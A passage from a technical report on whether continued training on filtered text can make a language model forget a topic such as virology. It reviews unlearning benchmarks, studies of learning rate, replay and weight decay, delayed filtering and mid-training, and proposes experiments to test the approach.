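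GPT-4o matched each of the model's answers to the most similar of several candidates: the true answer, the reference model's answer or one of several wrong ones. The table also gives the overlap with the true answer and the extraction strength, which is higher when the model can reproduce the rest of an answer exactly from a shorter opening. Rezaei and colleagues don't report the 1B model's scores before it was trained on the web text, so the first column uses scores from their 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a rough guide.

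| Measure on the forgotten authors | 8B model, no web text | 1B model after web text | 1B reference after web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer was not the closest match | 3% | 48% | 83% |
| Overlap with the true answer | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Extraction strength | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Even if the 1B model had started at 0% on the first measure, the web text would have closed 48/83, or 58%, of the gap. If the 1B model started where the 8B model did, the web text closed 56% of the gap in matching the facts, 82% in overlap and 87% in extraction strength, so the exact wording would have faded more than the facts. *DUSK* (2025) found a similar split with methods that target the forget set. Most of them reduced word-for-word repetition, but the models still answered questions about facts that appeared only in the forgotten documents.

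The web text didn't contain the retained authors either, and the model seems to have lost some of its knowledge of them too. It scored 66% on questions about them, while the 8B model without web text scored 100%. The experiment therefore measures how quickly recently learned facts fade during unrelated training. Isolating the effect of leaving out the forgotten authors would take a control run with those authors mixed into the web text.

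### Implanted facts and pretrained knowledge

TOFU and MUSE teach the model the unwanted material in a short fine-tune just before researchers try to remove it, so the reference model takes little compute to train. Peleg and colleagues object that in a deployed model, the unwanted knowledge is entangled with the model's other knowledge. Each TOFU author appears in only 20 questions, and the model reads each question five times. Such facts are probably easier to remove, as Deeb and Roger's fine-tuned birthdays were, so continued training on filtered text could do well on TOFU and still fail to remove knowledge of virology.

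Some evidence points the other way. A 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, cited by Rezaei and colleagues, found that unlearning is hardest when the target data comes late in training, as it does in these benchmarks. But that finding is about unlearning methods, and facts that are hard to remove deliberately could still fade during ordinary training.

Maini and colleagues defend the use of implanted facts because they expect most deletion requests to concern private people who appear in a handful of documents, whom a model would have learned about only briefly. By that argument, TOFU is a reasonable guide to whether continued training on filtered text would make a model forget a stray personal detail. It is a much weaker guide to whether the model would forget a whole field of science.

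Another problem with the Harry Potter half of MUSE is that the reference model starts from the same pretrained base as the others, and that base was almost certainly trained on a great deal of text about Harry Potter. The reference model skipped only the last fine-tune, so it is far from equivalent to a model that was never trained on the subject. The news half avoids this by using articles from after August 2023, which can't have been in Llama 2 7B's pretraining data, as *Unilogit* (2025) notes. In *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues similarly use synthetic short novels, because facts from a real book may also appear in documents that the model is supposed to keep.

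### How the retain set changes the result

Benchmark designers usually choose a retain set that closely resembles the forget set. Jeung and colleagues call the retained examples "neighboring". In TOFU, the same GPT-4 prompt produced both sets. Training on the retain set could preserve the knowledge to be forgotten by reinforcing weights that both sets depend on, or disrupt it by teaching the model different answers to similar questions.

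Maini and colleagues' results show how much the forget and retain sets have in common. When they used gradient difference to make Llama 2 7B forget ten authors, its answers about the retained authors also got much worse. Its answers about real authors suffered less, and its general knowledge hardly changed. If damage spreads most to the closest material, the benefit of further training probably does too, so training only on TOFU's retain set would help the model remember the authors it is meant to forget.

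The effect should be stronger with the Harry Potter books, because the fan encyclopedia retells the stories. *GROM* (2026) describes the books and the encyclopedia as entangled because both concern the same fictional universe. Training only on the encyclopedia would show the model many of the facts it is supposed to forget, but give it little practice at reproducing the books' original sentences.

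Peleg and colleagues tested how much the choice of data matters by trying to make Llama 3.2 3B forget the Challenger disaster, using either an earlier dataset or their own, which includes retain questions at graded distances from the topic. With the earlier dataset, gradient difference cut the model's accuracy on retained questions from 51% to 24%. With theirs, accuracy fell only to 45%, and the share of target facts that the model still revealed in response to at least one test question was 4% instead of 16%. They also changed the forget questions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the retain questions alone.

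A filtered pretraining corpus is as broad as C4 but also contains text on topics close to the missing one, such as cell biology. To imitate this in TOFU, researchers could continue training the same model in separate runs on web text alone, on web text mixed with data about the retained authors, and, as a control, on that mixture with data about the forgotten authors left in. They would also need to record the model's scores before this training starts. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two GPUs, so compute is unlikely to be the reason the benchmarks lack this baseline.

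## Can learning rate, replay and training length be set so that the removed topic is forgotten?

These settings strongly affect how much a model forgets, but published experiments give little reason to think they can confine the forgetting to one topic. Most of the evidence comes from research on continued pretraining, where developers teach a model new material and try to limit forgetting by keeping the learning rate low and mixing in old data. Filtered continuation is meant to make the model forget something, so the obvious plan is to raise the learning rate and leave out the old data.

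### Raising the learning rate

In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) started with a 410-million-parameter model that had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed English corpus. They continued training it, without replay, on SlimPajama, a newer corpus of 297 billion tokens from similar sources. They warmed the learning rate back up to a peak of 1.5, 3 or 6 × 10⁻⁴, then lowered it to a tenth of the peak. Higher peaks made the model better at SlimPajama and worse at the Pile. The length of the warmup hardly mattered. Skipping it caused a spike in the loss, but after 50 billion tokens the runs looked much the same.

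Rewarming the learning rate raised the loss even when the new text came from the Pile itself, with nothing removed. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien et al., 2024) measured this in a 405-million-parameter model. With a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.10 when training continued on the Pile and by up to 0.35 when it continued on SlimPajama. With twice that peak, the rises were up to 0.20 and 0.45. The difference between the two corpora was 0.25 at both peaks, so doubling the learning rate raised the loss more without increasing the part caused by changing the data.

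These are the peaks of single runs, early in training, and the difference might have grown later. Still, the extra 0.10 in the second SlimPajama run came entirely from the learning rate, so a filtered experiment needs an unfiltered control at each learning rate it uses.

Resetting the optimizer does similar harm. Public model releases often leave out the running averages of past gradients that AdamW keeps, so Ibrahim and colleagues started each new dataset without them. When they trained on three portions of SlimPajama in turn, the loss jumped at the start of each portion. With schedules that held the learning rate constant between portions, the models recovered immediately. These schedules also avoid rewarming, because developers lower the rate only to finish a model and resume from a checkpoint saved before that. This would suit a filtered continuation well, since it removes a source of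 damage unrelated to the filter. O'Brien and colleagues' 500-billion-token checkpoint lacks this advantage because their learning rate had already fallen by then.

### The selectivity problem

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate how much further training raises the loss on the original data as

rise in loss ≈ ½ d² κ

where d is the distance the weights have moved and κ (kappa) is the curvature of the loss in that direction. They leave out the gradient, which is small after long pretraining. The forget domain and the retain data have their own curvatures, κ_f and κ_r, so the damage to one divided by the damage to the other is

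(½ d² κ_f) / (½ d² κ_r) = κ_f / κ_r

A higher learning rate moves the weights farther, but it doesn't change the ratio of damage in the forget domain to damage elsewhere. To damage the forget domain more than the rest, training has to move the weights in a direction that affects that domain more.

The learning rate can also influence the direction in which a model changes. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each on conversations with an AI assistant. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher rates had changed their internal representations more. They had also lost more of their general abilities, which this method needs to preserve. Harmon and colleagues similarly found that continued pretraining on code or mathematics caused forgetting across many subjects, with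 no single category responsible.

A high learning rate could still help if training on the filtered text then reversed the increase in loss everywhere except in the forget domain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewarming raises the loss by 0.40 on both the retain data and the forget domain. Continuing on unfiltered text reverses 90% of the increase on both, leaving 0.04. Continuing on filtered text also reverses 90% of the increase on the retain data, but only 75% on the forget domain, leaving 0.10 there. Filtering has therefore raised the forget loss by 0.06. If the never-taught model's forget loss is 0.52 above the control's, the removal fraction is 0.06/0.52, or about 12%.

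If the model still repaired the same shares of the damage, doubling the initial damage would double the removal fraction to 23% and leave the retain loss only 0.08 higher than before. The plan therefore depends on the forget domain recovering much more slowly than the retained domains. The difference may be small for virology, because a filtered corpus still has cell biology, chemistry and ordinary English, and relearning those restores much of what virology relies on.

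Gupta and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of repair. When they raised the learning rate again and continued training on the Pile, the model's perplexities (a measure derived from the loss) on the Pile and SlimPajama rose and then fell together along nearly a straight line. They suggest that the weights leave a minimum as the learning rate rises and return towards the same minimum as it falls. If this also happened when training on filtered text, the topic would seem to disappear while the learning rate was high and come back as it decayed. Researchers should therefore compare models only after the learning rate has come down.

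### Training for longer

With enough new text, a model loses most of its advantage on its original corpus. For comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models from scratch on the new corpora alone, so these models never saw the Pile. The table shows each model's loss on the Pile. The last column divides the rise in loss during continued training by the gap in loss between the original model and the one that never saw the Pile.

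| Model and new corpus | Original model | After continuation without replay | Never saw the Pile | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405M, SlimPajama (300 billion tokens) | 2.17 | 2.44 | 2.51 | 79% |
| 10B, SlimPajama (300 billion tokens) | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.08 | 70% |
| 405M, German web text (200 billion tokens) | 2.17 | 3.56 | 3.97 | 77% |

These shares resemble removal fractions, but they use the original model in place of a control, and the models that never saw the Pile had less training overall. The shares are much higher than the analysis of a missing topic would suggest, probably because a whole new corpus conflicts with far more of what the model had learned than a corpus missing one topic does. The continuations were about as long as the original training run, so they would save little compute.

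Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the path a model takes between its old corpus and its new one. They trained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on web text, then continued on more academic text or on law. The loss on the old text is the sum of two parts. One is the loss the model would have had if it had stayed on the old corpus, which they predict using a formula from *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024). The other is the rise caused by changing the data:

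ΔL = B · [1 − (1 + E·S)^(−β)]

S is the sum of the learning rates over the steps of the continuation, B is the rise that ΔL eventually approaches, and E and β (beta) determine how quickly it gets there. The loss rises fast at first and then more and more slowly. Because the rise depends on learning rate and steps only through S, training at half the learning rate for twice as many steps should produce the same rise. Marek and colleagues found that more steps could similarly make up for a lower learning rate, but only when rates were low. At higher rates, their models forgot more English by the time they reached the same loss on Spanish.

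Wang and colleagues expect that after unlimited training the loss would match that of a model trained from scratch on the new corpus. If this also held for a filtered corpus, continued training on it would eventually reproduce the never-taught model. But they extrapolate from finite runs in which the whole corpus changed. The two-weight model never forgets the topic, however long it is trained, because nothing in the retain data depends on the second weight.

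Longer training may even improve a model's predictions on the removed topic. Wang and colleagues found that when the two corpora are similar, or the original model has not finished learning, the loss on the old text can rise at first and later fall below where it started. A web corpus with virology removed is very similar to the original, so training on its general text might improve the model's predictions on virology more than the lack of virology text worsens them. Training on unfiltered text would probably improve them even more, so the filter would still have an effect, but the filtered model would end up better at virology than it was before the continued training.

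Models forget more slowly in continuations of a more practical length. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of educational web text, then on up to 50 billion tokens of mathematical text. The model's average accuracy on six tests of language and common sense declined gradually as the continuation grew. Replaying 8 billion tokens of the original text kept accuracy higher at every length. Fifty billion tokens of very different text were therefore enough to cause measurable forgetting, but *EvoLM* didn't test whether the model forgot any particular topic that the mathematical text left out.

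### What replay would protect

Even small amounts of replay reduce forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues replaced part of the new corpus with text from the Pile, keeping the total number of tokens the same, and measured the final loss on the Pile. The 405-million-parameter model started with a loss of 2.17.

| Share of replay | After SlimPajama | After German |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 3.56 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.83 |
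| 5% | 2.23 | 2.57 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.46 |
| 25% | not tested | 2.33 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.24 |

Using 1% replay prevented two thirds of the forgetting when the model was trained on SlimPajama and about half when it was trained on German. The model still learned the new corpora almost as well as without replay.

This makes leaks a serious problem for a filtered continuation. Unfiltered replay would bring back forget-domain text at a reduced rate, and the table suggests that even a reduced rate can preserve a lot. The comparison isn't exact, because 1% of these runs was two or three billion tokens, far more than a filter would leak in a short continuation. Also, part of what replay protected in the German run must have been general English ability, which any English text would have protected.

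Wang and colleagues' fitted formula predicts that replaying 10% of the old corpus would reduce the rise in loss from the change of data by less than 2% in their 106-million-parameter model, whereas it prevented 85% of the forgetting in Ibrahim and colleagues' SlimPajama run. The studies used different corpora, model sizes and training lengths, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. A team planning a filtered continuation could measure the effect of leaked forget-domain text directly by adding known amounts of it to a few runs.

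Developers who don't have the original corpus can generate replay text with the model itself. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data. The generated text worked about as well as real text when they penalized changes in the model's predictions. One of their three published samples begins with the title of a randomized controlled trial, so a large set of samples would probably include biomedical papers. Those would need filtering too.

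Even perfectly filtered replay preserves some of what the model learned about the removed topic. If the topic is virology, for example, replaying cell biology maintains features that the two subjects share. Leaving out everything near the topic would make the model forget more of those features, but it would also forget the neighboring subjects. Replay can therefore protect general abilities during continued training, but it can't determine which of the shared features the model forgets.

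It is also hard to choose the amount of replay from performance on the new data. Qi and colleagues continued training models for 50 billion tokens with different amounts of replay, then did some fine-tuning. The models solved 19.3% of a set of school mathematics problems with no replay, 16.2% with 1.6 billion replay tokens, 21.0% with 8 billion and 15.2% with 16 billion. The scores fall, rise and fall again as replay increases, which suggests chance accounts for some of the differences. Qi and colleagues recommend about 5% replay, but the mixture with the highest score contained 16%.

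### Weight decay and batch size

Weight decay is more promising in one respect, because it wears away every weight while training on the filtered text rebuilds the ones it needs. If a weight receives no gradient at all, the share of it that remains after a continuation is about

e^(−λS)

where λ (lambda) is the decay setting and S is again the sum of the learning rates. Take a common setting of 0.1, a learning rate that falls along a cosine from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and O'Brien and colleagues' batches of 4.2 million tokens. Such a weight would shrink by 0.4% over one billion tokens, 18% over 50 billion and 86% over 500 billion.

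Raising the decay setting to 1.0 would give the same 86% over 50 billion tokens. That would shorten training meaningfully if the model stayed usable, but strong decay also shrinks weights the model needs for the retain data, so the general loss would probably rise. Most work on weight decay has not studied whether a model forgets a topic it no longer sees. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that models pretrained with larger weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning, which is a result about learning new things rather than forgetting.

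For a fixed learning rate and number of tokens, smaller batches mean more steps, which increases S and the effect of weight decay. They also make the gradients noisier. Wang and colleagues fitted the same form of equation to continuations with batches of 1 million and 8 million tokens, with different constants for each. They trained with a different sequence length for the larger batches, so their results don't isolate the effect of batch size. Noise from small batches should also disturb performance on the retain data, so the forgetting it causes would not be limited to the removed topic.

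### Are heavily trained models easier to disturb?

Some base models lose old abilities more easily than others. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from a single pretraining run of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving throughout that run, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the one from 2.3 trillion. In small models trained from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, fine-tuning at a given learning rate did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. They didn't see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

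Rofin and colleagues trace much of the fragility to the decay of the learning rate at the end of pretraining. They studied SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the rate constant for most of the run and then lowered it. When the decay began, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped, as did the model's sensitivity to small changes in its weights. They acknowledge that this is a correlation in existing training runs. An effect of decay would help explain why Wang and colleagues, who used constant rates when they compared starting checkpoints, found that changing the data raised the loss by the same amount from each one. But decay can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the ones trained for longer were nevertheless more fragile.

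Watts and colleagues tested ways to make pretrained models forget less during fine-tuning. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5. When they had pretrained the model with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well after a small disturbance, the rise was only about 0.1 at the same loss on code. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decays during pretraining also reduced forgetting. A developer who wants the model to forget would therefore do the opposite and start from a model pretrained with a low peak learning rate, a long decay and a great deal of training. Many finished models have had at least the long decay and extensive training, which is mildly encouraging for filtered continuation.

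However, all these studies measured the loss of general abilities. A fragile model loses more when training continues on filtered text, which may help remove the forget domain but also leaves more to repair with the retain data. None of the studies tested whether the forget domain recovers more slowly than everything else.

### A sweep that could answer the question

A direct test would vary the peak learning rate and the length of the continuation together. O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model would be a good starting point. The test could use peaks of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1 × 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, and lengths of 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens. For each of the twelve combinations, the researcher would continue training the unfiltered 500-billion-token checkpoint on filtered text and, as the control, on unfiltered text. A checkpoint that had never been trained on the topic would get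 the same filtered continuation. Every run would end with the learning rate decayed close to zero.

That comes to 36 runs and 732 billion tokens, or about 20,800 H100-hours, a third more than training the model from scratch once. The longest runs take most of that time. Doing only the runs of 1 and 10 billion tokens would take about 3,700 hours, and the researcher could fit a formula like Wang and colleagues' to the results to decide which longer runs to try. The researcher could then vary replay and weight decay at the most promising settings, with new controls each time.

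The results should be plotted with loss on retain data on the horizontal axis and loss on the forget domain on the vertical axis. If rewarming raises both losses together, the unfiltered runs should lie roughly along a rising line, like the one Gupta and colleagues found. Filtered runs on the same line would mean that the model had only become worse in general. Selective forgetting would put them above the line, with a higher forget loss at the same retain loss, and a successful setting would bring the filtered run close to the never-taught model. A second plot with loss on cell biology on the horizontal axis would show whether the model had also lost neighboring subjects. Any setting that passed would still need a relearning test.

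No published run appears to have found such a setting. Gupta, Ibrahim, Wang, Qi and their colleagues all measured how models forgot an old corpus as a whole, or general abilities. None compared what a model still knew about a single removed topic with what a model never taught that topic knew. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) is similar in that it specifies only what a model should keep, but it is designed to make the model forget everything else, so it doesn't preserve general knowledge outside the retained data on purpose.

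Part of the answer may be available without new training. The Pile includes a large collection of biomedical papers, which SlimPajama doesn't have as a separate source. Ibrahim and colleagues have released most of their checkpoints, so somebody could measure how much the move from the Pile to SlimPajama raised the loss on those papers, compared with sources that both corpora share. SlimPajama's web pages contain some biomedical text, but the continuation was as long as the original training, so the model had ample opportunity to forget. If loss rose no more on the biomedical papers than on the shared sources, a shorter filtered continuation would have little chance of removing virology.

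## How much of the effect of filtering is lost when it starts late in training?

A filter that starts late loses most of its effect, according to the most direct experiment on the question. By one measure, starting a medical filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A filtered continuation starts even later, after the model has trained on the whole corpus. It is most likely to work on material that a model learns mainly at the end of training.

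### Turning the filter on partway through

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford considered developers who would rather filter only part of the corpus, or only the mid-training data. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters and varied when the medical filter started. The models trained on every token until then. After that, medical tokens remained in the input, but the models were no longer trained to predict them.

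As in their main experiment, they judged the filter by how much less compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = (compute of the filtered model) / (compute of an unfiltered model with the same medical loss)

Starting the filter 40% of the way through training produced about a tenth of the slowdown that filtering from the start did. Rathi and Radford describe filtering only towards the end as exponentially worse than filtering throughout.

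A tenfold drop in slowdown is less drastic when converted into loss. The unfiltered models' loss falls roughly as a power of compute, with some exponent α, so at equal compute

ln(filtered loss) − ln(unfiltered loss) = α · ln(slowdown)

If filtering from the start gives a slowdown of 1,000, a tenfold drop reduces it to 100 and leaves two thirds of the rise in log loss. If the slowdown is only 10, the same drop removes the whole rise.

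### Extending the curve to the end of training

If "exponentially" is literally true, each further delay of the same length divides the slowdown by the same factor. The slowdown must be 1 when the delay is 100%, because a filter that never comes on has no effect. A curve that falls by a factor of 10 over the first 40% and ends at 1 must start at 10^(1/0.4), or about 316. If the filter is on for the last fraction x of training, the slowdown is then 316ˣ. The table applies this formula to a model that has already read 500 billion unfiltered tokens.

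| Filtered tokens added | Share of all training | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 1.01 |
| 10 billion | 2% | 1.12 |
| 50 billion | 9% | 1.7 |
| 500 billion | 50% | 18 |

On this curve, the rise in log loss is x times the full rise, so x is also a rough estimate of the removal fraction. A continuation as long as O'Brien and colleagues' mid-training stage would achieve about 9% of the effect of filtering, and a continuation of one billion tokens would achieve almost none. The estimate extrapolates a result from small models well beyond the 40% delay it is based on, so only its approximate size is informative.

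The learning rate is one reason it could be too low. In Rathi and Radford's runs, the rate climbed for the first 10% of training and then fell along a cosine to a tenth of its peak. The last tenth of training accounts for only 2% of the learning rate summed over all steps, so a filter that starts then has little chance to change the model, whatever the text. Rewarming the learning rate gives a continuation more influence. The mid-training stage in *Deep Ignorance* accounted for 9% of the tokens and about 9% of the summed learning rate, assuming it peaked at the same rate as the main stage. But a higher rate doesn't direct the extra change at the forget domain, so the previous section's problem remains.

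The estimate could be too high because of the kind of filter used. A model that kept everything it had learned by the 40% mark would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 40% of the compute, which is a slowdown by a factor of 2.5. The curve above gives a factor of 316^0.6, or about 32. If that is roughly right, the models got considerably worse at medicine after filtering began.

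Some of this may be real forgetting, but a token filter also lowers the scores of medical words. Filtering whole documents would probably lower them much less. Rathi and Radford didn't measure how quickly the models with delayed filters relearned medicine, which would have helped distinguish lost knowledge from suppressed vocabulary.

### The missing models in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues varied the strength of their biology filter separately in the main stage and in mid-training, but every filtered model had a filter in both stages. Among these models, the strength of the mid-training filter made no clear difference. Replacing the blocklist with the looser two-stage filter lowered the multiple-choice score by about 1.5 points and raised the cloze score by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

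Grouping the models by whether each training stage used any filter shows what is missing. The scores are for the cloze questions, where random guessing gives 25%.

| | Unfiltered mid-training | Filtered mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered main stage | 36.3% | not trained |
| Filtered main stage | not trained | 24.4–26.8% |

The model missing from the top row is a filtered continuation. The one missing from the bottom row would show how much of the topic a model learns from mid-training alone. O'Brien and colleagues have released the checkpoints from the end of the main stage, both training corpora and their filtering code, so anyone with about 2,800 H100-hours could train both missing models. A useful first step that requires no training would be to test the unfiltered checkpoint from before mid-training, which would show how much of the final model's 11-point advantage in biology came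 from mid-training.

If filtered mid-training achieved only 9% of the full effect, it would lower the cloze score by about one point. The standard error on 1,076 questions is about 1.5 points, so the test would probably not detect a drop that small. Loss on held-out virology papers would be a more sensitive measure.

The effect could also be much larger than 9%, because the topic isn't spread evenly through training. O'Brien and colleagues put extra scientific text into mid-training so that their unfiltered model would do well on the biology test, and academic papers made up 23% of that stage's tokens. With the classifier's threshold set at 0.5, the filter removed 2.02% of documents in mid-training, or about 1.8 million, and 0.94% in the main stage, or about 3.9 million. Mid-training therefore had 9% of the tokens but nearly a third of the documents most clearly about the topic, although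 its documents were on average less than half as long as those in the main stage. Filtering mid-training would remove those documents, but the model would already have trained on the other two thirds.

### Why mid-training has so much influence

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mid-training, which continues the original learning rate schedule and keeps some of the original data, from continued pretraining, which often does neither. Filtered mid-training is therefore the kind of filtered continuation that changes the original training least, but it requires a checkpoint from before the final learning rate decay.

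Part of the influence of text used late in pretraining comes from its timing. While the learning rate is high, each batch changes the weights a lot, and later batches can undo the change. As the rate falls, the model settles into a solution that suits the text it is training on, and no later pretraining text moves it away from that solution. Tu and colleagues report that developers save their best data for this period because the model converges better.

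The choice of data seems to matter more. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 100 billion. The developers screened candidate datasets with short runs, most of them on 5 billion tokens of the dataset and 5 billion of web text. After one such run, with synthetic math problems, the model scored 38 points higher than before on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems.

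They also made two full-length runs, one without any math, code or worked reasoning, and the other without any question-answering or instruction data, though it kept web text.

| Tests | No math, code or reasoning | No question-answering or instructions | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Filling gaps in code | 0.1 | 37.7 | 31.7 |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
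| Other subjects, multiple choice | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Questions with open answers | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |

The first run is the closest of these to a filtered continuation. Leaving math, code and reasoning out of less than 2% of training cut the math score by more than half. The gap mostly reflects what the model didn't learn, rather than what it forgot. The extreme case is filling gaps in code, an exercise that the developers introduced in mid-training. A model that wasn't trained on this exercise scored almost zero on it, although it had read a great deal of code in pretraining.

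Scores that depend more on knowledge changed less. Leaving out question-answering and instruction data lowered them by 4 to 8 points, and some of that drop may be because the model had less practice answering questions. Neither run removed a field of knowledge, so we can't tell from the table what would happen to a model's knowledge of virology.

A late change of data can also have little effect. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model from Switzerland, includes trial runs in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens while its learning rate fell to zero. Replacing 30% of the usual mixture with web text selected for educational value raised average accuracy only from 44.7% to 45.4%. The contrast with the jump on GSM8K suggests that late data has a large effect on a benchmark score mainly when it teaches something the benchmark specifically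 requires.

### Better text is not filtered text

Mid-training already involves a lot of selection, which could be mistaken for filtering. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens in five stages, and the selection became stricter over time. For its best-covered languages other than English, the first stage used the top third of web pages by quality, and the last two used the top tenth. The final 1.5 trillion tokens also included a cleaned copy of Wikipedia, translated texts and practice tasks. Separate filters removed toxic text and pages whose owners had opted out of AI training.

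Selecting training data for quality can increase the share of text on an unwanted scientific topic. Tu and colleagues describe one widely used classifier that scores pages on academic subject matter and polished writing, and a review article on viral vectors would score highly on both. The Olmo 3 mixture draws 5% of its tokens from scientific PDFs and another 5% from a web crawl chosen for science and technology. Its developers also kept 22% of the tokens as general web pages so that the model wouldn't drift too far from its pretraining data. When training continues on filtered text, replaying general web pages in this way could help preserve the model's knowledge of the topic, through passing mentions.

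The effect on abusive writing is probably the opposite, since little of it looks educational. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that selecting educational text tends to reduce toxicity but lets some harmful examples through. In either case, a developer who wants to remove a topic needs a filter designed for it.

A public mid-training mixture would be a good place to apply a filter, because other developers reuse it. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers mid-trained it on three versions of the Olmo 3 mixture and averaged the resulting weights. Filtering the shared mixture once would affect every later model built with it, although each would still have what it learned in its main pretraining stage.

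### Adding a topic early or late

Developers face the same question of timing when they want to improve a model's knowledge of a specialist field rather than limit it. When a one-billion-parameter model is pretrained on ordinary text mixed with repeated passes over 300 million tokens of music notation, then fine-tuned on the same music, its loss on unseen music is about 2% lower than that of a model trained on the music only during fine-tuning. The advantage is 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Replaying general text during fine-tuning doesn't close the gap for music, so early exposure has a benefit that later training doesn't reproduce.

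This supports the idea that early data has a lasting effect, but the differences are small. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding them in the last tenth of a long pretraining run works better than including them from the start, because the model overfits when it repeats a small corpus too many times.

Sam and colleagues found another hint that early text matters more. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with text rated safe. At different points they added examples of refusals and harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the dangers. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 12.7% when the additions were there from the start, 10.0% when they began after 20% of training and 5.8% when they began after 60%. A model that never received them scored 6.0%. These are single runs, and average scores across seven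 tests differed by less than two points. The best time to start also depended on the goal, since the models that produced the least harmful text under ordinary sampling were often those that received the additions after 20% or 60% of training.

The order of filtered and unfiltered text matters too. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train a public model on filtered text from the start, then train a copy on the missing text for trusted users. This is plausible because Marosi and Antal's Rust model recovered most of its missing vocabulary after a small amount of training. A filtered continuation reverses this order, so the model has to lose something it has already learned.

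### What a late filter can still prevent

The gap between a filtered continuation and its unfiltered control has two parts. With L for the loss on the forget domain,

L_filtered − L_control = (L_original − L_control) + (L_filtered − L_original)

The first part is what the control learned about the topic during the extra training, and the second is how much worse the filtered model became. In the earlier invented example, the original model had a loss of 2.42, the control 2.38 and the filtered model 2.46, so each part is 0.04. In a mid-training stage full of scientific papers, the first part could be much larger. The removal fraction would then be fairly large even if the filtered model had forgotten nothing.

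Filtering those papers out of mid-training has some value, because a laboratory detail that appears only in a few specialist papers might never reach the model if those papers appear only in that stage. The Olmo 3 developers used similar reasoning when they removed benchmark questions from their training data. They concentrated on mid-training and the stage after it, citing earlier research that found memorization is strongest near the end of training. Copies of the questions earlier in pretraining mattered less to them, presumably because a model has more time to forget the exact wording. Their program looked for short runs of words that matched a test question, then checked the surrounding text before removing the document.

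A whole scientific field is different, because text about it appears throughout pretraining and its facts support one another. If filtering starts late, a model could have a good general grasp of virology but lack the newest or rarest results. It would probably learn these quickly from the right papers, since related knowledge speeds up learning.

Developers also need a checkpoint from before mid-training to use this kind of prevention. Most finished base models have already been trained on curated scientific text, so developers who start from one can only try to remove that knowledge by continuing to train it on filtered text.

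## Why is adding documents easier to imitate by continued training than removing them?

When developers add documents to a continuation, every batch trains the model to predict them. Leaving a topic out gives the model no such training. In one experiment, training a finished model on half a billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI systems changed its choices more than filtering out discussion of AI from the start of training did. But adding text doesn't necessarily erase what it contradicts, and an attempt to strengthen a biology filter by adding false papers failed.

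### The added text supplies its own signal

In the two-weight model, continued training exactly imitates adding virology, although the removal fraction was zero. Suppose the model has trained only on the retain example, with the input (1, 0) and the right answer 2, so its weights are (2, 0). It then continues training on that example and the virology example, which has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 5. Only the weights (2, 3) fit both examples, so continued training and training from scratch both reach them.

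If the model trains on the new example without replaying the old one, both weights rise by 1.5. It then gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one changes from 2 to 3.5.

For a larger model, let q be the share of new documents in the continuation, with replay making up the rest. One small step of gradient descent changes the loss on the new documents by

ΔL_new ≈ −η [q |g_new|² + (1 − q)(g_new · g_replay)]

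The first term always lowers the loss. The second is usually small, because the average gradient on text the model has already trained on is close to zero. A filtered continuation has no term like the first, so it raises the loss on the missing topic only through the side effect derived earlier, η · [p / (1 − p)] · |g_f|².

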